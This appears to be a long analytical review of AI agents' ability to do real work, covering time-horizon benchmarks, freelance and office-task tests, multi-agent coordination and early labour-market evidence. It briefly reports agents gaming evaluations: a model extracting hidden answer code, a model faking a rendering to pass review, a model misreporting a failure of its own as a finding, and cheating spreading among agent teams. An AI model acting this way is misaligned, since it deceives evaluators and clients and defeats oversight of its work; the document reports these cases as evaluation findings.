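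Cheating by AI models has made the measurements harder to interpret. METR (2026) detected more of it in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

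### What a 50% horizon implies for reliable work

An employer usually needs far better than a 50% chance of success. Suppose an agent has the same small risk of ruining the work in every minute. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

success = 2^(−t/h)

The longest task an agent can do with 99% reliability is then h × log₂(1/0.99), or about h/69, where h is its 50% horizon. The table applies this formula to a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

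| Success rate needed | Longest task | With h = 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | h | 16 hours |
| 80% | h/3.1 | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | h/6.6 | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | h/69 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | h/693 | 1.4 minutes |

An agent that completes half of all 16-hour tasks might therefore be reliable enough to work unchecked for only a quarter of an hour. To do a 40-hour task with 99% reliability, it would need a 50% horizon of about 2,760 hours, meaning it could complete half of all tasks of that length. If horizons double every four months, roughly the pace METR has measured, the 50% horizon would grow from 16 hours to 2,760 in about two and a half years.

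The same formula implies that success at any given task length can rise quickly. Going from a 10% to a 90% success rate would take a 22-fold increase in h, or about 18 months at that pace. An occupation whose tasks were all of similar length could go from mostly safe to mostly automatable in that time, even if AI improved at a steady exponential rate.

### Does the risk stay constant?

Measured success rates don't fit the constant-risk formula well. By that formula, GPT-5's 80% horizon should have been 44 minutes. It was 25 minutes, as tdko, in *tdko's shortform*, noted on a web forum. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR initially credited with a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours. Constant risk would put its 80% horizon at about 4 hours 40 minutes, but METR's estimate was 1 hour 3 minutes. (METR corrected an error in its method the following month, which changed its estimates.)

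METR's fitted curve falls more gradually with task length than the constant-risk formula does. The table compares that formula with a curve of the same type as METR's that passes through GPT-5's two published horizons.

| Task length | Success if risk is constant | Success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 99% | 97% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |

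On the fitted curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon is about 30 seconds, compared with two minutes under constant risk. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Going from 10% to 90% success at a given task length would take about 31 months on the fitted curve, compared with 18 under constant risk.

A likely reason for the poor fit is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A commenter in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon*, another forum discussion, noted that Opus 4.5 passed a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks but about half of the four-to-16-hour tasks. At the time, the suite had only 14 tasks between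 one and four hours long, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

Automating the chains of steps that Demirer and colleagues model saves less time when retries don't work. Retrying helps with the third of tasks that have mixed results, but not with tasks the agent always fails. A firm that can tell which kinds of task the agent always succeeds at can still hand those over completely, whatever the average success rate.

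### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole projects that clients once paid freelancers to do. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours per project. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

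The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports completion rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of the improvement came from having a second agent criticise the work and the first revise it. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times the usual limit.

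The budget matters for employers too. The freelancers' projects were worth about $600 on average. If Fable 5 used its full $150 budget on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, before paying anyone to identify the acceptable ones. Actual spending was lower because many projects stayed under the limit, and a client could lower the cost further by using AI only for the kinds of project it does well.

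People are still needed to judge which results are acceptable. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times the share that human evaluators passed. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a rendering of a bathroom. An evaluator had to open the 3D model to see that the rendering did not match it.

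GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, tests more ordinary office work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The best model won or tied 48% of comparisons in September 2025, and GPT-5.2 reached 71% that December. The agent gets a complete brief and submits its work once, so the test doesn't measure how well it can find out what a client wants or revise the work after comments.

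Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object that GDPval chooses fields by their share of the economy, although AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their test has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first overall, despite doing badly at software engineering. GDPval's broader coverage is an advantage for forecasting effects on jobs, because few people work in fields like chip design.

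Two other tests include some of the messiness of a real workplace. APEX-Agents, by the AI training company Mercor, has 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The agent has to find what it needs among a project's files and messages, and it passes a task only if its work meets every criterion experts set. In January 2026, the best agent passed 24% of the tasks on its first attempt.

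TheAgentCompany, a benchmark released in December 2024 by researchers led by Carnegie Mellon University, simulates a small software firm. Its 175 tasks cover programming, finance, administration and personnel, and agents can message colleagues played by language models. Agents earn partial credit for reaching checkpoints. The best agent at release fully completed 24% of tasks, and the best a few months later completed about 30%. The researchers had no human scores for comparison. These results are much too old to describe current agents, but some of the failures involved coordination. One agent could not find the right person to ask, so it gave another user that person's name.

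### Running a shop for months

Vending-Bench, from the testing company Andon Labs, measures whether an agent can keep a simple business going. The agent starts with $500, orders stock from simulated suppliers, sets prices and pays a small daily fee for its vending machine. In the first results, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,217 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model failed in some runs, often after it misjudged when a delivery would arrive. The failures did not cluster around when the agent's working memory filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

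A harder version runs for a simulated year. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. No individual step in this work is hard, so the shortfall has some other cause, which could be weak bargaining or poor product choices as easily as losing track of the business.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop lost money. Claude turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. A second phase used newer models, better cost-tracking tools, and rules that made Claude check prices and delivery times before replying to customers. The shop then mostly stopped losing money. Because the models, tools and rules all changed, the experiment can't separate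 their effects, but a fixed procedure could have prevented many of the early mistakes. Most of the customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed trying to trick Claude.

### High scores and rejected work

The same models do far better on self-contained problems than on whole pieces of work. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with automatic checks, and 80.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the freelance projects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar interactive puzzles.

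Epoch AI, a research institute, tested GPT-6 Astra and five other models on its own employees' work. The 11 realistic tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two newer models also fell short of the employee standard, although they led Epoch's index of general capability.

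An agent can score 65% and still rarely complete a whole task. If a task has ten criteria that must all be met, and the agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will complete the task about 1.3% of the time.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of an acceptable result |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 93% | 48% |
| 97% | 74% |
| 99% | 90% |

As the success rate rises from 80% to 99%, a task goes from nearly always needing repair to rarely needing it. The change is more gradual if failures tend to occur together. Epoch has already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Epoch's standards may be unusually strict, but this pattern matches what the threshold argument predicts for a single task. Automation saves little while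 someone has to fix every result, and AI takes over the task once that is no longer necessary.

### How much of the gap is coordination?

Project length explains less of the gap than METR's charts might suggest. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. If the risk of failure were constant for each hour of work, and Fable 5's 15.8% success rate applied to an 11.5-hour project, the model would complete about 85% of one-hour projects and only 0.2% of 40-hour ones. The Center for AI Safety found that agents still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

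GPT-5.2's results support the same conclusion. It matched or beat professionals in 71% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects, even though typical tasks in both take a person about a day. The freelance projects involve far more video, audio and 3D design, so the agent has to operate specialist software and judge how the result looks or sounds. Tool use and perception are therefore the most likely explanations for the difference.

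Coordination between people can't explain it, because neither test includes any.

| Test | Length for a person | Other people involved |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Seconds to many hours | None |
| GDPval | About 7 hours on average | None after the brief |
| Remote Labor Index | 11.5 hours (median) | None after the brief |
| APEX-Agents | Hours | Only through their files and messages |
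| TheAgentCompany | Not measured | Simulated colleagues |
| Vending-Bench | Up to a simulated year | Simulated suppliers and customers |
| Project Vend | Months | Real customers |

Poor coordination of an agent's own steps is harder to rule out as a cause of failure. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs in its pilot experiment returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was studying. An experienced researcher would have connected the missing answers with the limit. The mistake could be a failure to pass context from one step to the next, or just poor scientific judgment. A reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues cites an analysis of failed freelance projects in which 45.6% fell below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. Poor quality is mostly a failure at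 the task itself, but incomplete files may reflect poor organisation.

Missing context also matters, though its effect could be in either direction. METR's comparison is fair because its agents and human testers start with equally little background. In a real job, the employee has months of background that the agent lacks unless somebody writes it down. Epoch's agents had to gather context themselves and did worst when they had to infer a pattern, such as Epoch's style for graphics, from examples.

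A cleaner test would give an agent the steps of a project separately, with correct inputs each time, and then the whole project. If it completed each of five steps 90% of the time, it should complete the whole project about 59% of the time. If it did so only 40% of the time, the difficulty of connecting the steps would account for the difference. None of these tests makes that comparison. The results do show that agents still fail at plenty of work that involves no colleagues, which counts against the idea that coordination is the only thing keeping people employed. They provide little evidence of how well agents would handle the coordination Imas and colleagues have in mind, which takes place among members of an organisation.

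### How often people still step in

AI companies' own researchers probably use agents more heavily than anyone else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company's agents had reached the level of a "research intern", meaning they could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

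OpenAI published success rates for AI agents in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved inference (running finished models). Researchers choose what to delegate and may give agents harder work as the agents improve, so the success rate could stay flat despite considerable progress. The work is also expensive, with some researchers' agents using up to $23,000 of computing a day.

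Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data discredit forecasts based on METR's time horizons. Extending METR's trend with Epoch's capability index gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 177 times that in Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

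The discrepancy is large, but the 80% horizon exaggerates it. Suppose one request in six fails whatever its length, because it is unclear, impossible or beyond the agent's skills, and the rest follow the constant-risk formula. An agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks would then have an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes, as OpenAI's data imply. If every request followed the formula, the same 46% would give an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes. Naam is right that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to unsupervised work inside a company. But a short 80% horizon may arise because a minority of requests nearly always fail, rather than because agents start making mistakes after 12 minutes.

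AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is strong evidence that fully unattended work was still the exception at a leading AI company in October 2026. It is much weaker evidence about how many programmers the company needs, because the figure counts a change that needed one sentence of guidance the same as one that a person mostly wrote. Suppose 100 changes used to take four hours each. If 88 of them now take 15 minutes of a person's time and the rest take none, human work has fallen by about 95%. If the 88 take two hours each, it has fallen by 56%.

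## How well AI agents work together

Freelance projects and office benchmarks mostly test one agent at a time. An AI-only firm would need many agents that divide work, pass it on and check it. So far, adding agents has improved results much less than proportionally. Extra agents help with work that splits into separate parts, hinder each other when every step depends on the last, and usually use more computing for each result.

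### Three ways to run a team

In an independent team, several agents attempt the work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. With a central coordinator, one agent divides the work, hands out the parts and checks the results. In a peer-to-peer team, the agents read and respond to each other's work over several rounds.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared these arrangements with a single agent on six benchmarks. They used nine models, the newest from 2025, in teams of up to four, and gave each team the same total budget as the single agent. The table shows how much higher or lower each team's average score was than the single agent's.

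| Work | Single agent's score | Independent | Central coordinator | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

On the sixth benchmark, which covers command-line work, independent agents scored 2% higher than a single agent and centrally coordinated ones 19% lower.

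Financial analysis gained most from using a team of agents because its parts hardly depend on each other. One agent could read the news about a merger while a second read the company's filings and a third assessed its operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the blocks and craft. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

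Extra agents usually stopped helping once a single agent succeeded at more than about 45% of the tasks. Office tasks are an exception, and the statistical model behind this rule explains only 37% of the variation in results. The comparison was fair because single agents and teams had equal computing budgets, but a firm could pay for more computing than one agent would use.

### Where teams go wrong

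Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of agent teams into 14 types. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) draws on their first 200 or so records and attributes 42% of failures to how people specified the system and its tasks, 37% to misalignment between agents, and 21% to poor checking. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the collection later grew to 1,642 records from seven software frameworks.

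Imas and colleagues cite failure rates of 41% to 87% from the same research as evidence that agents coordinate badly. Those rates include every failed task, and a lone agent might have failed many of the same ones. If a team fails 60% of its tasks and each failure has a single cause, misalignment between agents accounts for 37% of the failures, or only about 22 of those 60 percentage points. But the specification category also includes some coordination failures, such as agents losing the conversation history or repeating finished steps, so coordination could account for well over 37% of failures.

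Weak checking lets an early mistake reach the final result. Suppose five agents work in sequence and each has a 95% chance of doing its part correctly. Without checks, the final result is right 77% of the time. If a check after each step caught and corrected four in five mistakes, the result would be right 95% of the time. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team whose later agents turned thin evidence into a confident probability because none of them examined the evidence. In another case from the paper, agents that criticised each other's forecasts suppressed a correct minority view.

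Kim and colleagues report that independent teams of agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated teams 4.4 times. The first number, which Imas and colleagues repeat, is an estimate of how much extra computing coordination failures cause, based on records of the agents' work. It does not measure how much more often teams fail. Independent teams failed about 63% of tasks and single agents about 53%, a ratio of only 1.2. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification did not significantly predict how well they did.

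### Thirty agents with one opinion

Several agents could check each other by voting, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, convert a team of N agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

ρ is the correlation between the agents' answers. If ρ is 0.2, ten agents are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones and thirty are equivalent to 4.4. Adding more agents never raises the effective size above 1/ρ, or five in this case.

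On hard multiple-choice questions, thirty agents that debated their answers were worth about 1.2 agents. On mathematical word problems, thirty debating agents were worth about 1.8, while thirty that only reconsidered their own answers were worth about six. Debate corrected some mistakes, but agents improved nearly as much by reconsidering their answers alone. Only mixing models from different developers raised the limit on what a group could achieve. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) also finds that adding more identical agents soon stops helping.

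Correlated errors limit how reliable a team can become. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes having several agents do each step and accepting the consensus. If five agents are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.12% of the time. If half of each agent's errors come from a misunderstanding that all five share, the majority is wrong about 2.5% of the time, and adding more agents barely helps.

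Bertalanič and Fortuna mostly tested small open models on short questions that every agent answered. Their results are a poor guide to how well agents work when they divide up a project, since agents with separate tasks don't need different opinions to be useful. The results are more relevant to whether such a team can check its own work.

### What ten agents produce

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, describes an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord of how performance grows with team size. It uses a scaling exponent, λ:

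output of N agents = N^λ × output of one agent

Ten agents produce ten times as much as one if λ is 1, but only about four times as much (10^0.6) if λ is 0.6. Ord finds that ten times as many agents give between three and five times the output, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. Economists have seen similar losses in large groups of people, so these results don't show that AI agents coordinate better than human teams do, or that AI has become supercooperative in the sense used in the model by Imas and colleagues.

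Ord measures a team's output by how many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a single agent would need to do as well. Ten agents at λ = 0.6 do as well as one agent that uses four times as many tokens as each of them, but their work may be much less than four times as valuable as what one of them would produce alone.

The exponent understates a team's value when speed matters, because the agents work at the same time. Ord's four-agent team used about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance, but it could in theory finish in half the time. The table applies λ = 0.6 to a job that takes one agent 40 hours.

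| Agents | Time to finish | Total computing, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours | 1 |
| 4 | 17 hours | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 10 hours | 2.5 times |
| 100 | 2.5 hours | 6.3 times |
| 1,000 | 38 minutes | 16 times |

That extra computing can protect jobs only if it is expensive enough. If one agent needs $20 of computing for the 40 hours, a hundred agents need about $126. A person paid $40 an hour would cost $1,600 and take all week. At those prices, even a very wasteful team of agents is far cheaper than the person, as long as its work is good enough.

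No single exponent fits all work. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates projects as networks of steps, where each step can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. If a project has 40 one-hour steps and ten of them must be done one after another, no team, human or AI, can finish in under ten hours. *Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the gains from adding agents depend on the task's structure, as they do for networks of ordinary computers.

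### How much the largest team owed to teamwork

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with 10,000 agents that used 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on such teams, described them in an interview as a way to do more thinking in parallel (Patel, 2026). He said a team is less efficient than a single agent, which has all the context, but people don't want to wait three years for an answer.

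According to 许 in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, Brown attributed no more than 10% of the result to teamwork and said the main cause was a strong general model. He also said the agents had worked out their own division of labour, review and hierarchy, despite losses from communication, duplicated work and split context. 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品* that OpenAI turned agent teams into a product twelve days after the interview.

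The 10% is an informed insider's judgement rather than a measurement, and it is compatible with a large effect on timing. If λ were 0.6 even for a team that size, one agent would have needed about 250 times as long, or two and a half years. It would have needed one year if λ were 0.5, and about six if λ were 0.7. Brown says there is not yet good science on teams this large, so these figures are only illustrations. They show how a team could add little to what AI can eventually solve and still bring the solution forward by years.

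### Teams of newer models

Results from late 2026 are mixed. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents at building software, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In a team, a lead agent could start other agents, give each a part of the work and assemble the results. Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents, and only GPT-6 Sol at medium reasoning effort did significantly better in a team. Having a single agent reason for longer was often a sensible alternative.

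*Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that comes closer to isolating coordination. Four agents had to reach a decision together. The evidence they all held pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them knew the facts that led to the right one. An insurance team might face this if every agent had read a report that a fire was accidental, but only one had seen the owner buy petrol.

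Most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time, so the teams failed because their agents did not combine what they knew. Claude Mythos 5, however, was right about 85% of the time, and Azhar and Warren say nobody knows why. This result shows that a new model can greatly improve at least one kind of coordination, but one result on one test doesn't refute Cemri and colleagues' earlier argument that better models alone would not fix all the failures in agent teams.

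*The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that interactions between the parts of a system can also produce failures that no single part shows. Checking each agent therefore can't replace checking the whole team. For example, cheating might spread if agents copied a teammate that got credit for a task without properly doing it.

A firm therefore can't safely estimate a team's failure rate from tests of single agents. An insurer might find that 2% of its agents skip the policy check when they work alone. If agents that see each other's work copy this shortcut, far more than 2% of claims could go wrong, and the agents that check the work might skip the policy check too.

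### Would one long-running agent be enough?

Teamwork between agents may not matter if a single agent can work for long enough. A single agent never has to pass on its context, and it did better than a team on sequential work in tests by Kim and colleagues. In many occupations, a firm wouldn't need a team of agents anyway. Most insurance claims have little to do with each other, so an insurer could replace 100 handlers with 100 agents that each follow their own files from start to finish. Poor coordination between those agents would do little to protect the handlers' jobs.

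Long runs also have diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracks agents on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and compares them with repeated fresh attempts. The best of ten fresh attempts has a ten-in-eleven chance of beating an eleventh, so each tenfold increase in the number of attempts brings the same gain in rank. Agents on one long run improve faster than this at first because they build on their earlier work, but eventually they improve no faster. After that point, a firm can divide the same budget among several agents with little loss and get the answer sooner.

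Developers are working on both approaches. According to OpenAI's *Builders guide to GPT-5.6*, the company trained the model to compress long conversations so that it can keep track of its work, and to run several agents in parallel. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that the benefits of parallel work will become too large to ignore as tasks get longer. Training agents to work together is difficult, however. Imas and colleagues cite OpenAI researchers who found that agents trained together easily fall into working independently instead of dividing the job.

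### Coordinating with people and other firms

Coordinating with copies may also be easier than coordinating with outsiders, such as a surveyor or a supplier, who have private information and their own interests. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures that arise when agents serve different principals and keep separate records. For example, an agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs, or may discover it only if the ability was described in the right words. Some older problems, such as losing a shared conversation history, disappear in this setting, so the list doesn't show that coordination with outsiders fails more often, only that it fails in different ways.

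Waiting is a more certain obstacle. If an agent needs five minutes for a claim and an outside surveyor needs three days, adding more agents won't settle it any sooner. But the agent can work on other claims in the meantime, so the delay doesn't require the insurer to employ more people.

Liang (2026) models how the need for human judgement limits automation. A project consists of many decisions, and a person has to deal with those that are new to the AI. As long as the share of new decisions is above zero, human work grows in proportion to the size of the project. The growth stops only when the share reaches zero, and Liang finds no stage in between. Most of the job loss could still come before that point. If the share falls from 10% to 1%, a project with 1,000 decisions needs a person for ten of them instead of 100.

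The surveyors and garages that an insurer deals with may also start to use agents. A surveyor's agent could send findings as soon as they were ready, in whatever form the insurer's agent needed, and a garage's agent could agree a price without a phone call. The claims handlers who now make those calls could then lose much of their work because of changes at other firms, even if their own employer's AI had not improved.

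## What hiring, employment and firm data show so far

Use of AI agents has grown quickly despite their weaknesses. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 AI models, agents' share of all text processed rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later. Labour market data now run to the summer of 2026, late enough to show whether employers have started hiring less because of agents.

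### Job postings at firms exposed to agents

Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, provide the most direct test so far. They had no record of which companies use agents, so they inferred each company's exposure from its share price. From OpenRouter's records they took the weekly growth in agentic tokens, meaning tokens in responses that end with the model calling an outside tool, such as a database. For each listed US company, they then used 26 weeks of data to estimate:

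stock return = a + β × growth in agentic tokens + b × market return

A company has a high β if its shares tend to do better than expected, given the market's return, in weeks when the use of agents grows unusually fast. Borri and colleagues recalculated β every month and compared it with each company's later job postings. Their sample has 1,784 companies and 34.8 million postings from January 2022 to July 2026.

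A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to AI agents (β) was associated with 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.20% over nine, after controlling for industry, month and characteristics such as company size. The difference over three months was too small to distinguish from zero. A similar measure of exposure to general AI use predicted slower growth only at nine months, and that link disappeared after controlling for exposure to agents. But the two measures have a correlation of about 0.6, so the data can't separate them cleanly.

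Another factor, such as a company's worsening prospects, might affect both its share price and its job postings. To reduce this problem, Borri and colleagues fixed each company's β just before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a new version of its coding agent, on 29 September 2025. Before then, posting growth had shown no clear difference between companies with high and low exposure. In the six months afterwards, growth was 4.73% lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure. Over nine months, average postings rose by about 7% in the least exposed quarter of companies and fell by about 1% in the most exposed quarter.

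These are modest changes in employment. Suppose a company replaces 20% of its staff each year and hires in proportion to its postings. If it posts 4.73% fewer jobs, its workforce will be about 1% smaller after a year.

The decline was mainly in junior and mid-level jobs. When the analysis also controls for general AI exposure, postings for non-senior jobs grew 4.54% less per standard deviation, while the estimate for senior jobs was 0.39% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Jobs asking for six or more years' experience also showed no clear decline. Advertised pay did not fall.

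### What share prices can and cannot identify

Investors seem to expect agents to help companies with a high β. A company about to lose its customers to AI-only firms would be more likely to have a negative β, but companies with low βs increased their job postings most. The results are therefore consistent with high-β companies needing fewer new staff as agents improve, and they provide no evidence that AI-only firms are driving out firms that employ people. The sample excludes unlisted start-ups, where AI-only firms would probably appear first.

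Some evidence suggests that β reflects real use of agents. Companies with a β one standard deviation higher were 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings over the next six months, compared with an average of 5.5%. The link between β and job postings also holds when Borri and colleagues compare postings for the same occupation at different companies.

Other results are harder to explain if agents are replacing workers directly. After the release, the estimated effect was largest in health care, at 6.71%, and close to zero in high technology and telecoms, where one would expect heavy use of coding agents. Postings for production and transport jobs slowed about as much as postings for managers and professionals, although software agents cannot do physical work such as loading lorries. A company that expects to save money might slow all its hiring, but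 β might also identify companies whose hiring was slowing for other reasons.

The effect also did not grow with the use of agents. Agentic tokens on OpenRouter increased about fiftyfold between October 2025 and June 2026, while the estimated gap in postings peaked at 7.6% in January and was 5.4% in June. Companies may have reacted to what they expected of agents rather than to how much they used them. Or something else may have affected the same companies that autumn.

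Exposure to agents explains less than 1% of the differences between companies in job-posting growth after the release. The average effect may still be real, but a company's β is a very weak predictor of whether that company will cut its hiring.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure to AI, mainly using scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

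Their August 2026 revision finds no widespread job loss. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, compared with 6% across the sample. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

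The gap comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, both in exposed occupations and in others. Nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had left that age group by June 2026. If employers had stopped hiring young people for exposed occupations, almost nobody aged 22 to 25 would still have been working in them, so a fall of 11% means employers kept hiring many young people.

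The gap has not widened faster since agents became common. It was 15% in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and grew by another four points in the next 11 months. It therefore widened by about 5.6 points a year in the first period and 4.4 in the second. Rounding makes the comparison rough, but a large new effect of agents on young people's employment should have made the gap widen faster.

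It is uncertain whether AI caused the gap. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the difference to nine points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to eight, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Education may explain the gap instead, or AI may mainly affect the work graduates do, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

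Exposed and unexposed occupations also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary published with the revision, acknowledges that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. It also reports that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. Earlier versions of the study relied on such estimates for their headline results.

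The best argument that AI plays a part is the pattern across occupations. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people tend to have Claude do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Interest rates don't obviously explain that difference. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) argues that higher rates affected employment generally but are a poor explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring.

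Exposure scores are a weakness of this approach. Lund and colleagues describe research by Frank and colleagues in which different scores were only weakly correlated and sometimes contradicted each other. They also cite Dominski and Lee, who found that a ten-point rise in an occupation's exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. Losses that large would be hard to reconcile with the growth ADP recorded in the most exposed occupations.

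### Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not

Comparing occupations cannot show whether the employers hiring fewer young people are the ones using AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, examine this at the firm level, using online résumés and job postings that cover 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to early 2025. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone who builds generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, and these made up 3.7% of the firms and had about 16% of the jobs.

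Junior employment followed similar trends at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022, then fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms within six quarters. Senior employment showed no break in trend. Again, the decline came mainly from reduced hiring. Adopters' advertisements for junior jobs also became less likely to list tasks that AI can do, which supports the idea that AI had taken over some of that work.

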